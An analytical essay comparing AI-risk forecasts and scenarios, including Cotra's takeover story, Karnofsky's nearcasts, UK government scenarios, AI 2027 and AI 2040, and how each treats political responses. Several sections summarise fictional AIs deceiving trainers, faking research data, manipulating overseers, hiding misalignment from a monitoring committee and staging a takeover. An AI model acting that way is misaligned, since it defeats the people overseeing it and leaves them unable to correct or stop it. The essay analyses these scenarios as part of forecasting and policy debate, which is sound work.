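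Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex. Magma's staff reward whatever looks good to them, and they make mistakes, so Alex sometimes earns a higher reward by deceiving them than by being honest. A model that understands how its trainers work would therefore learn to look safe whenever they might check. Later, Magma uses a huge number of copies of Alex for research, and its staff gradually lose track of what the copies are doing. Eventually a coup becomes the surest way for Alex to get a high reward, or to pursue almost any other goal it may have picked up.

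The scenario includes reactions to incidents, but only weak ones. If Magma's staff catch Alex breaking the rules, they penalise the behaviour, look for similar cases and train against those too. Cotra expects this to make Alex more patient, because the penalties fall only on attempts that people detect in time. The racing-forward assumption rules out restraint by laboratories. Cotra's three assumptions don't mention governments or voters, but the racing-forward assumption also rules out effective regulation, because a law that forced companies to stop would break it just as a voluntary pause would.

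### Does the forecast stay conditional?

Near the start, Cotra writes that a takeover "looks like the best-guess default absent specific efforts to prevent it". The words "absent specific efforts" make this a no-intervention baseline, but a hurried reader could take it for a prediction, because people usually call something their best guess when they expect it to happen.

Cotra is "substantially less optimistic" than the many safety researchers who hope that laboratories will slow down once their models become dangerous. Cotra expects that if anyone can build enormously powerful AI, someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, will race to do it, and everyone else will feel pressure to get there first. The essay gives no fuller argument for this. Cotra adds that the racing-forward assumption "might end up being accurate", in which case the naive-safety assumption might in effect hold too,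 because the least cautious developers would be in the lead.

In the closing section, Cotra still limits the main claim to what happens without specific countermeasures, and admits to not being confident even of that. The remarks about racing are a separate forecast about politics, with no numerical estimate. Combining the two would come close to predicting takeover, which Cotra never does.

The gap between the two claims depends on the missing numbers. Suppose, using invented figures, that companies have a 50% chance of racing forward, the training method has a 50% chance of scaling far enough, and the chance of a takeover is 60% if all three assumptions hold. If the chance of a merely naive safety effort is 40% whatever else happens, this route to takeover contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 6%, to the overall risk. If racing raises the chance of a naive effort to 80%, the contribution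 doubles to 12%. AI might also take over if one of the assumptions fails, so the total would be higher. Still, someone can accept that takeover is more likely than not under Cotra's assumptions and think it fairly unlikely overall.

The story also makes simplifications that have little to do with policy. In it, one company trains one model from scratch in a laboratory, then releases it into a world that AI has barely changed. Cotra calls this exact story very unlikely and expects slower progress, more specialised models and years of learning through use. Cotra still argues that a more realistic story would reach the same conclusion unless it changed one of the three assumptions.

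The sudden release in Cotra's story deserves more scrutiny than the essay gives it. If models instead improve over many years while millions of people use them, people have more time to notice trouble, and the assumptions about racing and naive safety become harder to maintain. Cotra acknowledges that the fast version is scarier because it leaves less time to develop safer training. The sudden release is therefore partly an assumption about how people respond, since it gives them little chance to do so.

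Cotra draws the modest conclusion that AI companies should urgently engage with the argument, develop training methods that avoid the problem, and decide what evidence would make them stop. Many machine-learning researchers thought at the time that the usual process of finding and fixing bad behaviour would also prevent AI takeover. People who believe this have no reason to take special measures, and if they run the companies, they make the naive-safety assumption true. The forecast is meant to persuade people to act differently, which would make that assumption false, and Cotra hopes that agreement about the danger will make coordination easier.

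### Karnofsky's nearcasts

Cotra left the missing responses to Holden Karnofsky, then a colleague, who planned to relax the assumptions in later posts. Karnofsky favoured nearcasting, which means asking strategic questions about transformative AI as if it arrived in a world otherwise similar to today's. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a 2023 post on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, makes a comparison with a ship, saying that one can ask "what destination it's pointed at right now" before asking where it will end up.

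A nearcast holds more things fixed than a current-policies baseline does. Besides laws, it freezes the size of the safety research field, the habits of AI companies and the amount of public attention. The world may not change much if the technology arrives in two years, but if it takes twenty, the nearcast omits two decades of elections, accidents and legislation. Karnofsky thought the technology could arrive within ten years, which makes the method more reasonable. But his "today" was early 2023, and a nearcast made now would have to start from the laws and companies of 2026.

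The Cold Takes post calls its catastrophe a "basic default picture" of what happens if people pay little attention to the risk that AI will develop dangerous goals of its own. People in the story do respond to problems they can see. Companies train their customer service systems to stop giving false or offensive answers. More capable systems later fake research data, exploit security flaws to steal money, and emotionally manipulate the people who train them. The companies train the systems not to do these things, and the number of known incidents falls. Some people warn that the systems may just have become better at hiding this behavior. Others point to the falling numbers and worry that a competitor will get to market first.

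The companies in the story do react when AI systems steal money, but they fix the symptom and take the lack of new incidents as proof that the fix worked. Objecting that real companies would react therefore misses the point. A critic would have to argue that real companies would investigate further, or that somebody outside the companies would make them.

Karnofsky also considered a "minimal-dignity" future, where "dignity" is a wry term for how sensibly humanity handles the problem. In this future, the communities and research fields focused on existential risk from misaligned AI hardly grow in size or influence and make no very surprising discoveries, but everyone else can still act. This is a no-additional-effort baseline, like the Corps of Engineers' forecast without its own reservoir. Karnofsky thought humanity would still have a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover, but added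 that this was no reason to relax.

Much of that chance comes from uncertainty about how hard it would be to make roughly human-level AI do what people intend. Karnofsky found it plausible that the problem would turn out to be easy or extremely hard. If it is easy, cautious developers could use their AI systems for safety research and monitoring, and gradually come to outnumber and restrain the reckless ones.

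The baseline affects what kind of advice makes sense. If humanity almost certainly fails by default, it needs a complete plan in which several difficult things all go right, but if it starts with a fair chance, each measure can improve the odds even when others fail. Karnofsky therefore proposed measures that people could pursue separately, including technical research, safety standards and better information security. On this view even a weak voluntary standard with loopholes would be worth having, though someone who puts the starting odds near zero would probably consider it useless. Unfortunately, Karnofsky didn't say how large a "nontrivial" chance is, so people could accept the word while disagreeing about whether it means 10% or 60%.

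The minimal-dignity future is consistent with the story about stumbling into catastrophe. The story describes one way people could fail, and Karnofsky considered its details very unlikely to match the future. The minimal-dignity claim is about the odds across many possible stories, including some in which people are lucky.

### Five futures without British policy

Governments use scenarios to test their own plans, which gives them a different reason to leave out responses. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five for British officials to use this way. The office, which advises the UK government, developed the first set in 2023 and updated it with the AI Security Institute and the science ministry.

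To make its first set of scenarios, the Government Office for Science chose five important uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It discarded those that made no sense and asked experts to vote on the remaining 13. The experts picked the five they judged most diverse and informative. For the 2026 set, the office separated job losses from the adoption of AI, which made six uncertainties: adoption, job losses, capability, access to models, security and global cooperation. Each scenario gets a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty.

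Experts originally chose the scenarios for variety, so mass protests in two out of five stories don't make mass protests 40% likely.

| Scenario | Capability | Security | Cooperation | Examples of responses in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | 3 | Public opposition and legal liability limit the use of AI |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | 2 | Western countries regulate AI but have little hold over Chinese systems |
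| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | 5 | Dangerous incidents lead to better safety techniques and shared international standards |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | 1 | Large protests; populist parties campaign against AI |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | 1 | Mass protests; some developers stop releasing models that anyone can download |

A high security score means that AI systems do what people intend and cause less harm. Even a capability score of 1 means that systems are substantially better than those of 2026.

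All four kinds of response appear in the table. The Government Office for Science leaves out any policy intervention by the UK government, so that officials can add a policy and see what changes. If the baseline already included the policy, they would repeat the mistake of the Elliott City official who put the reservoir in both the baseline and the finished town. The result loosely resembles a no-additional-effort baseline in which the British government is the group that does nothing more. The resemblance is only loose because the Office doesn't estimate likelihoods, so it doesn't claim that everyone else behaves as expected.

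The exclusion is incomplete. In Augmented Growth, allies "including the EU and Five Eyes nations" have set up shared safety standards for the most capable AI systems. The UK belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, so it apparently already has international standards in this scenario. That makes the scenario a poor baseline for an official who wants to know what the UK would gain by pushing for them.

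The scope of the exclusion also varies. In its introduction, the Government Office for Science excludes interventions by the UK government, but its list of limitations excludes "government interventions" without saying whose. The second exclusion appears in a sentence about public trust, which the scenario writers think could be one of the most important influences on how widely people use AI, especially if it leads to significant government intervention. The scenarios include public distrust but leave out the government action it might cause. In Transformation Economy, AI is the decisive political issue and crowds are protesting against it, yet British ministers do nothing. Their inaction follows from the purpose of the exercise and is not a forecast.

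A third version appears in an annex on technical and economic conditions, where the Government Office for Science assumes that regulation, major redistribution such as a universal basic income, or public backlash "hasn't prevented this course of action". It notes that this applies to all five scenarios. People may still protest and foreign parliaments may still pass laws, but the scenarios assume that these responses aren't enough to stop the events they describe. This is probably the most important political assumption in the document, and the summary doesn't mention it.

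### Existential harm "without government intervention"

The Government Office for Science lists as a key finding that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". This is reasonable as a statement of what could happen. The last three words suggest that the danger comes from governments staying out, but the scenario behind the existential part of the claim looks very different from that.

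In the Take-Off scenario, the leading AI system has hidden goals, resists human control and runs critical infrastructure. In the most extreme case, it could threaten humanity's existence, according to the outlook for the 2030s. Governments intervene heavily throughout, but this makes the danger worse. The leading US companies have merged into a public-private partnership that controls who can use the best systems and gives the US government access first. China has nationalised its AI industry. The race between the two countries takes priority over safety.

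Take-Off leaves out the British government and describes Britain as a middle power that has lost much of its influence. Officials could usefully test whether British policy could make a difference there, but the Government Office for Science doesn't compare the scenario with a version in which Britain acts. The finding therefore supports the conclusion that some plausible futures are dangerous enough for governments to prepare for, but it doesn't show how much harm intervention would prevent.

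Officials can stress-test a plan against Take-Off without knowing how likely Take-Off is, as long as they believe it is possible. They need at least a rough probability to decide how much to spend on preparing for it, or whether to prepare for something else first. The climate researchers who designed the 2026 scenarios also declined to give probabilities, but they at least judged which emissions had become implausible.

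Some of the other key findings read like forecasts, even though the Government Office for Science asks readers not to interpret them as predictions. It writes that AI capabilities "will continue to increase" and expects a few companies to go on dominating the most advanced AI. The second expectation conflicts with Open Frontier, the scenario in which many companies and countries compete at the frontier, so it must rest on something besides the five scenarios, presumably the evidence and expert advice that went into them.

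The foreword expresses the hope that the scenarios will become "a shared baseline for cross-government thinking". But a department that uses the shared baseline leaves out what all the other departments will do. Suppose one ministry plans to license powerful AI models, another plans a new police unit for cybercrime, and either measure alone would prevent the same attacks. Against the shared baseline, each ministry can claim the whole benefit. The same error occurred in Elliott City, where the reservoir was credited with preventing damage that the county's floodwall would have prevented. A department would do better to add the others' likely measures to the baseline before it tests its own.

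The health department's adaptation, the first to be published, turned an uncertainty into an assumption by taking high AI capability as given. The Government Office for Science presents this work as a case study. The department kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended them towards more extreme conditions, and dropped the two futures in which progress slows. This is a sensible choice for finding weak points in hospitals and care homes. But someone who sees only the health department's version will find advanced AI in every future, and may conclude that the government expects it.

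### Forecasting models without a term for politics

Numerical models usually leave out responses with less explanation. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will automate all coding at a leading AI company, then all of the company's AI research, and when it will reach superintelligence. The model has no characters or plot, unlike the group's best-known work, *AI 2027*, a story that presents its events as a likely course.

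The forecast starts from the evaluator METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need for it. The modellers extend the trend in these measurements into the future and adjust it for several influences. For example, growth in computing power may slow down, and AI may speed up its own development. They then run many simulations with different settings to get a range of dates.

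Politics could enter the model through its inputs. The AI Futures Project expects growth in computing power, staff and data to slow eventually, and mentions limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. A government cap on computing power would have a similar effect, but the project doesn't mention one in its explanation of the model. The milestones describe what AI can do, so a law would delay them if it limited the training of new models, but not if it only kept AI out of courtrooms.

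The modellers each publish an "all-things-considered" forecast that corrects for things the model misses. Eli Lifland moves the median date from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model may contain unknown mistakes and because training data may run short. Daniel Kokotajlo adds about a year out of caution and widens the range in both directions. Neither gives a deliberate slowdown as a reason, although such a forecast is where one would expect to find regulation, public backlash or laboratory restraint. Lifland also links to a longer list of possible adjustments, which may include politics, but politics was not among his main reasons for the change.

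Lifland made a smaller allowance for unknown mistakes than for the group's previous model because the new one was better tested and less likely to contain bugs. Such an allowance could happen to account for political responses such as a treaty, but better software testing doesn't make a treaty less likely.

Leaving out government responses matters most after AI has taken over coding. Lifland raises the model's estimate of the chance that superintelligence follows within three years from 43% to 60%, partly because AI could also speed up chip design and production. By then, AI's effects on jobs and security would be hard to ignore, and three years is long enough for a government to act. Governments might also push for faster progress, as they do in Take-Off, so it isn't clear which way to adjust the estimate. An all-things-considered forecast for that period should still take government responses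 into account.

The group's next update, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026), used the same kinds of evidence. It moves Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also move about a year and a half earlier. The reasons include faster growth in METR's measurements, the quality of new models, rising revenue and the confidence of some researchers at AI companies, but not political developments.

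Such responses could matter as much. Suppose there is a 30% chance that governments or companies will impose a five-year delay (both figures are invented). The average arrival date then moves 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 years later, about as far as the whole update moved the dates earlier.

The forecast implicitly assumes that resistance to AI will keep slowing progress about as much as it has so far. METR's measurements come from a world with some regulation, some public hostility to AI and some cautious companies, so the data already include any delay these have caused. Extending the trend therefore differs slightly from assuming a world without policy. If governments become much stricter, progress will fall below the trend, and a model without a term for politics can't predict that change.

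Even simpler methods, such as extrapolating revenue, have the same weakness. The AI Futures Project calculates that if the leading AI companies' revenue kept growing about fourfold a year from $20 billion, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The modellers give this some weight but point out that every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually levelled off. The extrapolation also leaves out the higher taxes that voters would presumably demand long before AI companies earned most of the world's income.

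Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has built an economic model called GATE. As the AI Futures Project describes it, GATE estimates how much computing power it would take to train AI that can do almost everything, then calculates how AI would speed up research as it takes over more of the tasks involved. With its median settings, GATE projects that such AI will arrive in 2034. The description doesn't mention regulation, but it is only a few sentences long, so this is weak evidence that GATE leaves regulation out. Whether a model includes regulation matters more for an economic model than for a forecast of what AI can do, because AI adds to output only where people are allowed to use it. For example, a rule that a doctor must sign every prescription could slow economic growth without slowing AI research.

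The forecasters may still consider a slowdown possible. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Kokotajlo was calling for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China. Readers who want to know when superintelligence will arrive would also want to know how likely Kokotajlo thinks such an agreement is, and how far it would move the dates.

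## AI scenarios presented as the expected course

The AI Futures Project's numerical model has no term for politics, but politics plays a large part in the group's best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The scenario tells a month-by-month story in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own AI research and at the end of 2027 reaches superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Protesters, legislators and foreign governments all try to influence what happens. In one ending they fail, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and people stay in control.

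To keep the discussion technical, Cotra made political assumptions that she did not believe. *AI 2027* was an attempt to predict what would happen, so its political assumptions are part of the forecast.

### A forecast with two endings

The introduction to *AI 2027* gives the scenario's goal as "predictive accuracy." In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation, hoping for a self-fulfilling prophecy. They deny doing so and hope that what they depict never happens.

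*AI 2027* was written by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next, then scrapping the result and beginning again, many times. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The race ending was written first and, according to a note in the scenario, follows what seemed most plausible to its writers. The slowdown ending starts from the same point but follows what they thought would most likely keep humans in control. The race ending is therefore an attempt at a plain forecast, while the slowdown ending is a forecast conditional on things turning out well.

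In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, co-author Eli Lifland said the team tried to write down what it thought most likely on the big questions, including how far governments get involved. The details were bound to be improbable, and Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI develops in the story. The team added a second ending partly to work out what success would look like, and partly because it worried that a single ending would make it seem more confident than it was.

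A writer who always picks the most likely next step will leave out events that are unlikely in any one month but likely to happen at some point in the scenario. Lifland's example is an event with a 3% chance of happening each month. Over the 33 months from the scenario's publication to the end of 2027, the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63%. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few surprises.

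A response such as an emergency law or a sudden halt to training may be unlikely in any given month but likely at some point over several years. Surprises could also speed up AI development, but *Thoughts on AI 2027* argues that the delays would be larger. It is a review by one researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. The reviewer calls the AI 2027 scenario "unrealistically smooth" and lists events that could disrupt it, such as tariffs on chips, a war over Taiwan or new laws. In the reviewer's view, a hardware breakthrough might bring superintelligence forward, but by less than firm regulation could delay it.

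*AI 2027* tells a story that its authors knew was on the fast side. Most of them considered 2027 the single most likely year (the mode), but their medians were somewhat later, and in November 2025 they added a note to the website to make this clearer. The scenario is therefore closer to the most likely single story than to the expected course, which also has to account for slower futures. The difference is only a few years, but that is long enough for an election or a treaty.

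### What people do about the danger in *AI 2027*

Public anger begins well before the crisis. Late in 2026, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. By July 2027, 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25% approve. The White House knows that AI is unpopular, so it offers job training and unemployment insurance, points to the booming stock market, and carries on.

Attempts at regulation also start early. In February 2027 the President receives a memo with options that range from business as usual to nationalising OpenBrain. Advisers from the technology industry warn against nationalisation, and the President settles for extra security requirements in the company's defence contract. In July, OpenBrain's American rivals call for immediate regulation because they are falling behind, but by then the company has too much support from the President for them to succeed. China wants an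 arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats fail.

People respond to incidents in ways that make the race worse. Chinese spies steal the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) of OpenBrain's model Agent-2. The US government responds with tighter security and cyberattacks on China's leading AI company. Nobody proposes slowing down, and the theft narrows OpenBrain's lead over China. Later, outside evaluators find that a cheap new OpenBrain model could help amateurs build a biological weapon if terrorists got hold of its weights. OpenBrain releases the model a week after giving it to the evaluators, relying on its own servers to keep the weights safe.

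OpenBrain also shows some restraint when it decides not to release Agent-2. It cites the model's dangers, but mainly wants to use the model for its own research. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out in a footnote that such secrecy leaves the public with an increasingly outdated idea of what AI can do. Holding back a release can therefore delay a backlash, which is a good reason to distinguish it from holding back training.

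In September the company's safety researchers find signs that a later model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers didn't intend. They ask the company to stop using it until they know more. The executives are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and the Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

Then someone leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and many legislators say stopping AI is their top priority. One American in five names AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in. The US government sets up an Oversight Committee of company managers and officials, and the safety researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4 inside the company.

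In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The company's quick fixes make the warning signs go away without solving the problem, and Agent-4 carries on more cautiously than before. Its successor, Agent-5, works out what evidence would make the committee stop and makes sure none appears. In November China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", although most Americans favour negotiating.

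All four responses occur in the scenario, but they fail. China is too close behind for American leaders to feel able to stop, events move too fast for Congress, and the AI hides the evidence that would justify stopping it. As with Karnofsky's story, a critic has to say which reaction would have turned out differently. Obvious candidates include the committee's decision on Agent-4, since two changed votes would have stopped its use.

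The treatment of Congress is probably the weakest part of AI 2027. Legislators who call stopping AI their top priority in October play no further part before the decisive steps in November. Two months is very short for passing a law, but the timetable is one of the scenario's least certain elements. AI 2027 estimates that AI would take about a year to go from doing most of an OpenBrain engineer's job to outperforming everyone at everything, and treats a pace up to five times slower or faster as plausible. A five-year version that began in January 2027 would include a presidential election and a midterm, giving voters, who disapprove of OpenBrain by more than two to one, a chance to respond.

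Agent-5's deception is harder for a critic to deal with. Once the overseers depend on the AI for their information, more public concern doesn't necessarily help, because the people with the power to stop the AI will see reassuring evidence. This argument depends on a technical forecast of how well an AI could deceive its monitors, and "AI 2027" acknowledges that from Agent-4 onwards it is guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most fields.

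### Is only the race ending realistic?

MIRI's reviewer of AI 2027 calls the race ending "the only realistic path presented" and says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". The reviewer expects alarms to be so ambiguous that people in power learn to ignore them. In the reviewer's view, a country that stopped alone would fall behind, and if America and China both paused, enthusiasts would take the models elsewhere and start again. The reviewer thinks only a worldwide moratorium is likely to work, but that it would be extremely hard to achieve.

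In contrast to the complaint about sleepwalk bias, the reviewer finds *AI 2027* too generous about how people would behave, and remarks that if 20% of Americans name AI as the most important problem, the vast majority still aren't taking it seriously. In the reviewer's version, OpenBrain is popular because its AI is good at public relations and many people regard it as a friend. The reviewer still sees some chance that superintelligence is decades away, and wants people to push hard for a slowdown despite considering one unlikely.

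The review offers judgement rather than data, but it suggests that some data might come from publishing statistics on how the tabletop exercises ended. These statistics wouldn't be probabilities, because the participants who play the President are probably unlike real presidents, and people who volunteer may already worry about AI. They would still show whether the 6–4 vote was a typical result or an unusual one.

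AXRP's interview with Lifland partly supports the objection. For a while the team tried to write a slowdown ending that would work even if researchers needed more than two or three months to make AI safe, but it couldn't find political assumptions that seemed realistic. In the published ending a few months are enough, and the team admits that its technical assumptions are optimistic. The company returns to a design that humans can monitor more easily and builds better-behaved models from there. The race with China then resumes. The President chooses outright victory over restraint or a deal, and the two countries reach a treaty only after their AIs negotiate it.

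Even the hopeful ending shows people responding only modestly, and this works because the technical problem turns out to be easy enough. If researchers had needed two years to solve it, the committee could have voted the same way and the outcome might have been as bad as in the race ending.

*Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits *AI 2027* with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026. The blog's writer, Scott Alexander, also helped write the scenario, so this assessment isn't independent. The scenario's later dates look too early to its lead author, Kokotajlo. In the story, AI masters every cognitive task in AI research in August 2027. Rodriguez and Cox, who work on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, report that when Kokotajlo spoke to the podcast in 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end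 of 2028.

Accurate predictions about coding agents are little evidence that the forecast's political predictions are right. The theft, the leak, the committee and the refused treaty are all set in 2027, so nobody can check them yet. If the technology arrives later than forecast, it may never be possible to test them fairly against the dates given.

### Plan A and the race it is meant to replace

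In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments do act. Under its "Plan A", a verified agreement between the two countries delays superintelligence until 2040. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by both governments. Plan D, the racing path, reaches superintelligence around 2030 to 2031.

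*AI 2027* presented the race as the forecast and the slowdown as the alternative, whereas *AI 2040* makes the slowdown its main story and uses the race as a baseline for judging the slowdown's value. Readers who know the earlier work will naturally assume that the race is still the forecast, and Thomas Larsen and Kokotajlo talk as though it is. Larsen, who worked on both scenarios, told Axios that the world was "currently on track for this really scary status quo". 80,000 Hours' page for its interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, summarises the argument that making AI safe is probably possible with enough time, but that there won't be enough "on the current trajectory".

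"Status quo" is a strange name for a path on which superintelligence appears within about four years, because the politics would stay the same but the technology would change completely. Plan D therefore looks most like a forecast of what happens if governments take no decisive action, though they might still pass minor laws or hold summits.

The announcement of *AI 2040* gives no probability for either path and says only that Plan A is plausible enough to aim for. *Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, quotes *AI 2040* as saying that a well-implemented Plan A would probably avoid both a loss of control to AI and a dangerous concentration of power. That estimate assumes that governments adopt the plan and carry it out well. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 10% chance of an agreement, a 50% chance that governments then implement it well, and an 80% chance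 that it works if they do. The chance that Plan A is adopted and succeeds in this way is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 4%. *AI 2040* could accept those figures and still recommend the plan, since it may be the best one available.

Alexander's post describes Plan A as a wish list in which America makes only good choices and others behave naturally. This is the opposite of a no-additional-effort baseline, because it assumes that one actor does as well as it can rather than no more than it does now. Such a scenario is useful for testing whether a good American policy would work given how the rest of the world would react, but it gives no reason to expect America to adopt that policy.

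Plan A may not last, either. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader notes that the project expects the treaty to fall apart eventually and the arms race to resume. The aim is to get enough safety research done before then. The project also describes a Plan S, under which countries stop making the most advanced AI more capable. One author says in the discussion that Plan S is a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A. But the project thinks that even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse into another dangerous race within a decade or so. It describes the alternatives, including Plan S, in less detail than Plan A, so readers can see Plan A's practical difficulties much more clearly.

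Another commenter says one possible response is missing. The US government might take over the AI companies if voters are frightened of AI and politicians compete to offer dramatic solutions. The commenter notes that the government has legal powers it could use, and that a takeover would be easier to explain on a campaign trail than a treaty with verification rules. The criticism is fair, especially because *AI 2027* had the President consider nationalisation. The commenter also thinks the plan relies on politicians accepting, by 2028, the AI safety community's view that AI policy and relations with China are inseparable. That is a large political change, and its timing matters a great deal if the race would otherwise end in 2030.

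### Greenblatt's levels of political will

The letters match a scheme that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, set out in October 2025. He sorted plans for reducing the risk of misaligned AI by how much political will they need, because some plans, such as those that require a treaty, are feasible only with enough political will.

- **Plan A.** Countries make a strong international agreement that mostly ends the race and allows a slowdown of perhaps ten years.
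- **Plan B.** The US government treats a longer American lead as a top national security priority, which leaves one to three years for safety work.
- **Plan C.** Governments do little, but the leading company is willing to spend much of its lead, a matter of months, on safety.
- **Plan D.** The leading company doesn't take the danger very seriously in practice, though a few dozen people at most inside it do, and they get a small share of its computing power.
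- **Plan E.** Even that small group is missing or has almost no influence.

Plan A relies mainly on regulation, and Plan C on restraint by laboratories. Public backlash and reactions to incidents have no separate plan because they are possible causes of greater will to act. A serious accident might move the world from Plan D to Plan B, or it might change nothing, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

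In Plan D on this scale, a few employees are still trying to make the AI safe, and Greenblatt thinks their work affects the odds. Plan E is closer to a no-intervention baseline, at least inside the leading company. If Plan D in *AI 2040* means the same as in Greenblatt's scheme, then the "scary status quo" already includes some safety work, and a worse scenario is possible.

Greenblatt also gives rough odds for each level of will and for an AI takeover at each level, and considers D and E together much more likely than A and B. Someone who finds Greenblatt too pessimistic about politics can therefore change the first set of odds without changing the second. The scheme is a simplification, since a government that regulates strictly for two years and then gives up doesn't fit neatly under any letter.

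### What the Machine Intelligence Research Institute means by "default"

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI's governance team, write that "the default trajectory has a high likelihood of catastrophe", including human extinction. They then describe four ways in which governments might deal with advanced AI:

- **Light-Touch.** Governments regulate AI companies lightly, much as they do today.
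- **US National Project.** The US government races to build advanced AI and to control its development everywhere.
- **Threat of Sabotage.** Countries hold one another back by sabotaging, or threatening to sabotage, AI projects.
- **Off Switch and Halt.** Countries build the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI, and later use them to stop work on the most advanced systems.

They favour the halt and consider the risk on each of the other paths unacceptable.

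Barnett and Scher don't think Light-Touch will last, although it is the obvious candidate for the "default" because it is closest to the present. They expect governments to step in as AI becomes more important to national security. If "default" meant Light-Touch, the headline warning would be about a future they don't expect, and "trajectory" would be a strange word for a path they think the world will leave.

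The most charitable reading is that "default" covers every path on which countries don't arrange a halt. The world may start with light regulation and then move to a national project or threats of sabotage, and they consider all of these dangerous. Their list of dangers fits this reading. It includes loss of control of AI, misuse by rogue actors, war between great powers, and authoritarian lock-in, in which a regime uses AI to make its power permanent. A government that has taken charge of AI is more likely to cause the last two than one that has left it to private companies.

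Read this way, the claim is consistent. It includes every government response except a halt, and assumes that those responses will fail or make things worse. Barnett and Scher already expect governments to get involved, so a critic needs to show that some response other than a halt can make AI reasonably safe.

Readers who take "default" to mean that governments do nothing may conclude that almost any government action would help, and support a national project that the authors consider unacceptably dangerous. The claim also doesn't include an estimate of how likely a halt is, so it is a conditional forecast, although "default trajectory" makes it sound unconditional. The phrase "without an international halt" would have been clearer.

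### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as *AI 2027*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They present "normal technology" as a description of today's AI, a prediction about its future and a prescription for how to treat it. They openly combine prediction with recommendation, which Kokotajlo and colleagues deny doing in *AI 2027*.

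Their best argument is that inventions take time to have an effect. Someone has to turn a new method into a product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and production around the motors, which took decades. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill people, because regulators, courts and insurers want evidence of safety first. These constraints already exist, and they slow adoption even if nobody foresees superintelligence.

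Self-driving cars show how an incident can lead to a regulatory response and how the market can reward the more careful company. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the robotaxi business. Waymo, a competitor with a better safety record, kept expanding.

On this view, the race ending of *AI 2027* depends on officials behaving very unusually. Within a few months the government and the armed forces give Agent-5 broad powers, and America and China later set up special economic zones that exempt robot factories from the usual rules. *AI 2027* does include normal government delays, since procurement rules slow the Defense Department's use of AI in 2026. It relies on fear of China and an extremely persuasive AI to explain the change. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI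 will become much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, Agent-5 can't get its powers so easily, and existing constraints have time to work.

Their baseline leaves out what happens inside a company like OpenBrain, where most of the dangerous steps in *AI 2027* occur before the company sells anything. Agent-4 works on the company's own computers, where no customer, insurer or product safety agency examines it. Slow adoption in hospitals doesn't slow AI research, which takes place mostly on computers at the companies that make the tools. The quick spread of coding agents in early 2026 is some evidence that adoption can be fast where there are few rules and the work is easy to check. It doesn't show that hospitals or armies will adopt AI as fast, but AI research looks much more like coding than medicine.

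The baseline also relies on a political forecast that governments won't dismantle existing protections to win a race or please an industry. Part of the protection comes from inertia rather than from any response to danger. A hospital that hasn't got round to buying an AI system is safe from that system's mistakes only until it buys one. If AI makes adoption cheaper and easier, this protection will shrink without anyone deciding to remove it.

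Like "business as usual", the word "normal" can mislead by suggesting that nothing needs doing, when the prediction depends on thousands of inspectors, judges and engineers doing their jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend measures that make society more resilient to AI's failures.

Members of the two camps published a joint essay later in 2025. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until much stronger general AI arrived, and that such AI would not be a normal technology if it came soon. They still disagree mainly about whether and when it will arrive. Someone who thinks it is far off can reasonably expect familiar institutions to cope, but someone who expects it within a few years has to explain what would handle it in their place.

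### The scenarios compared

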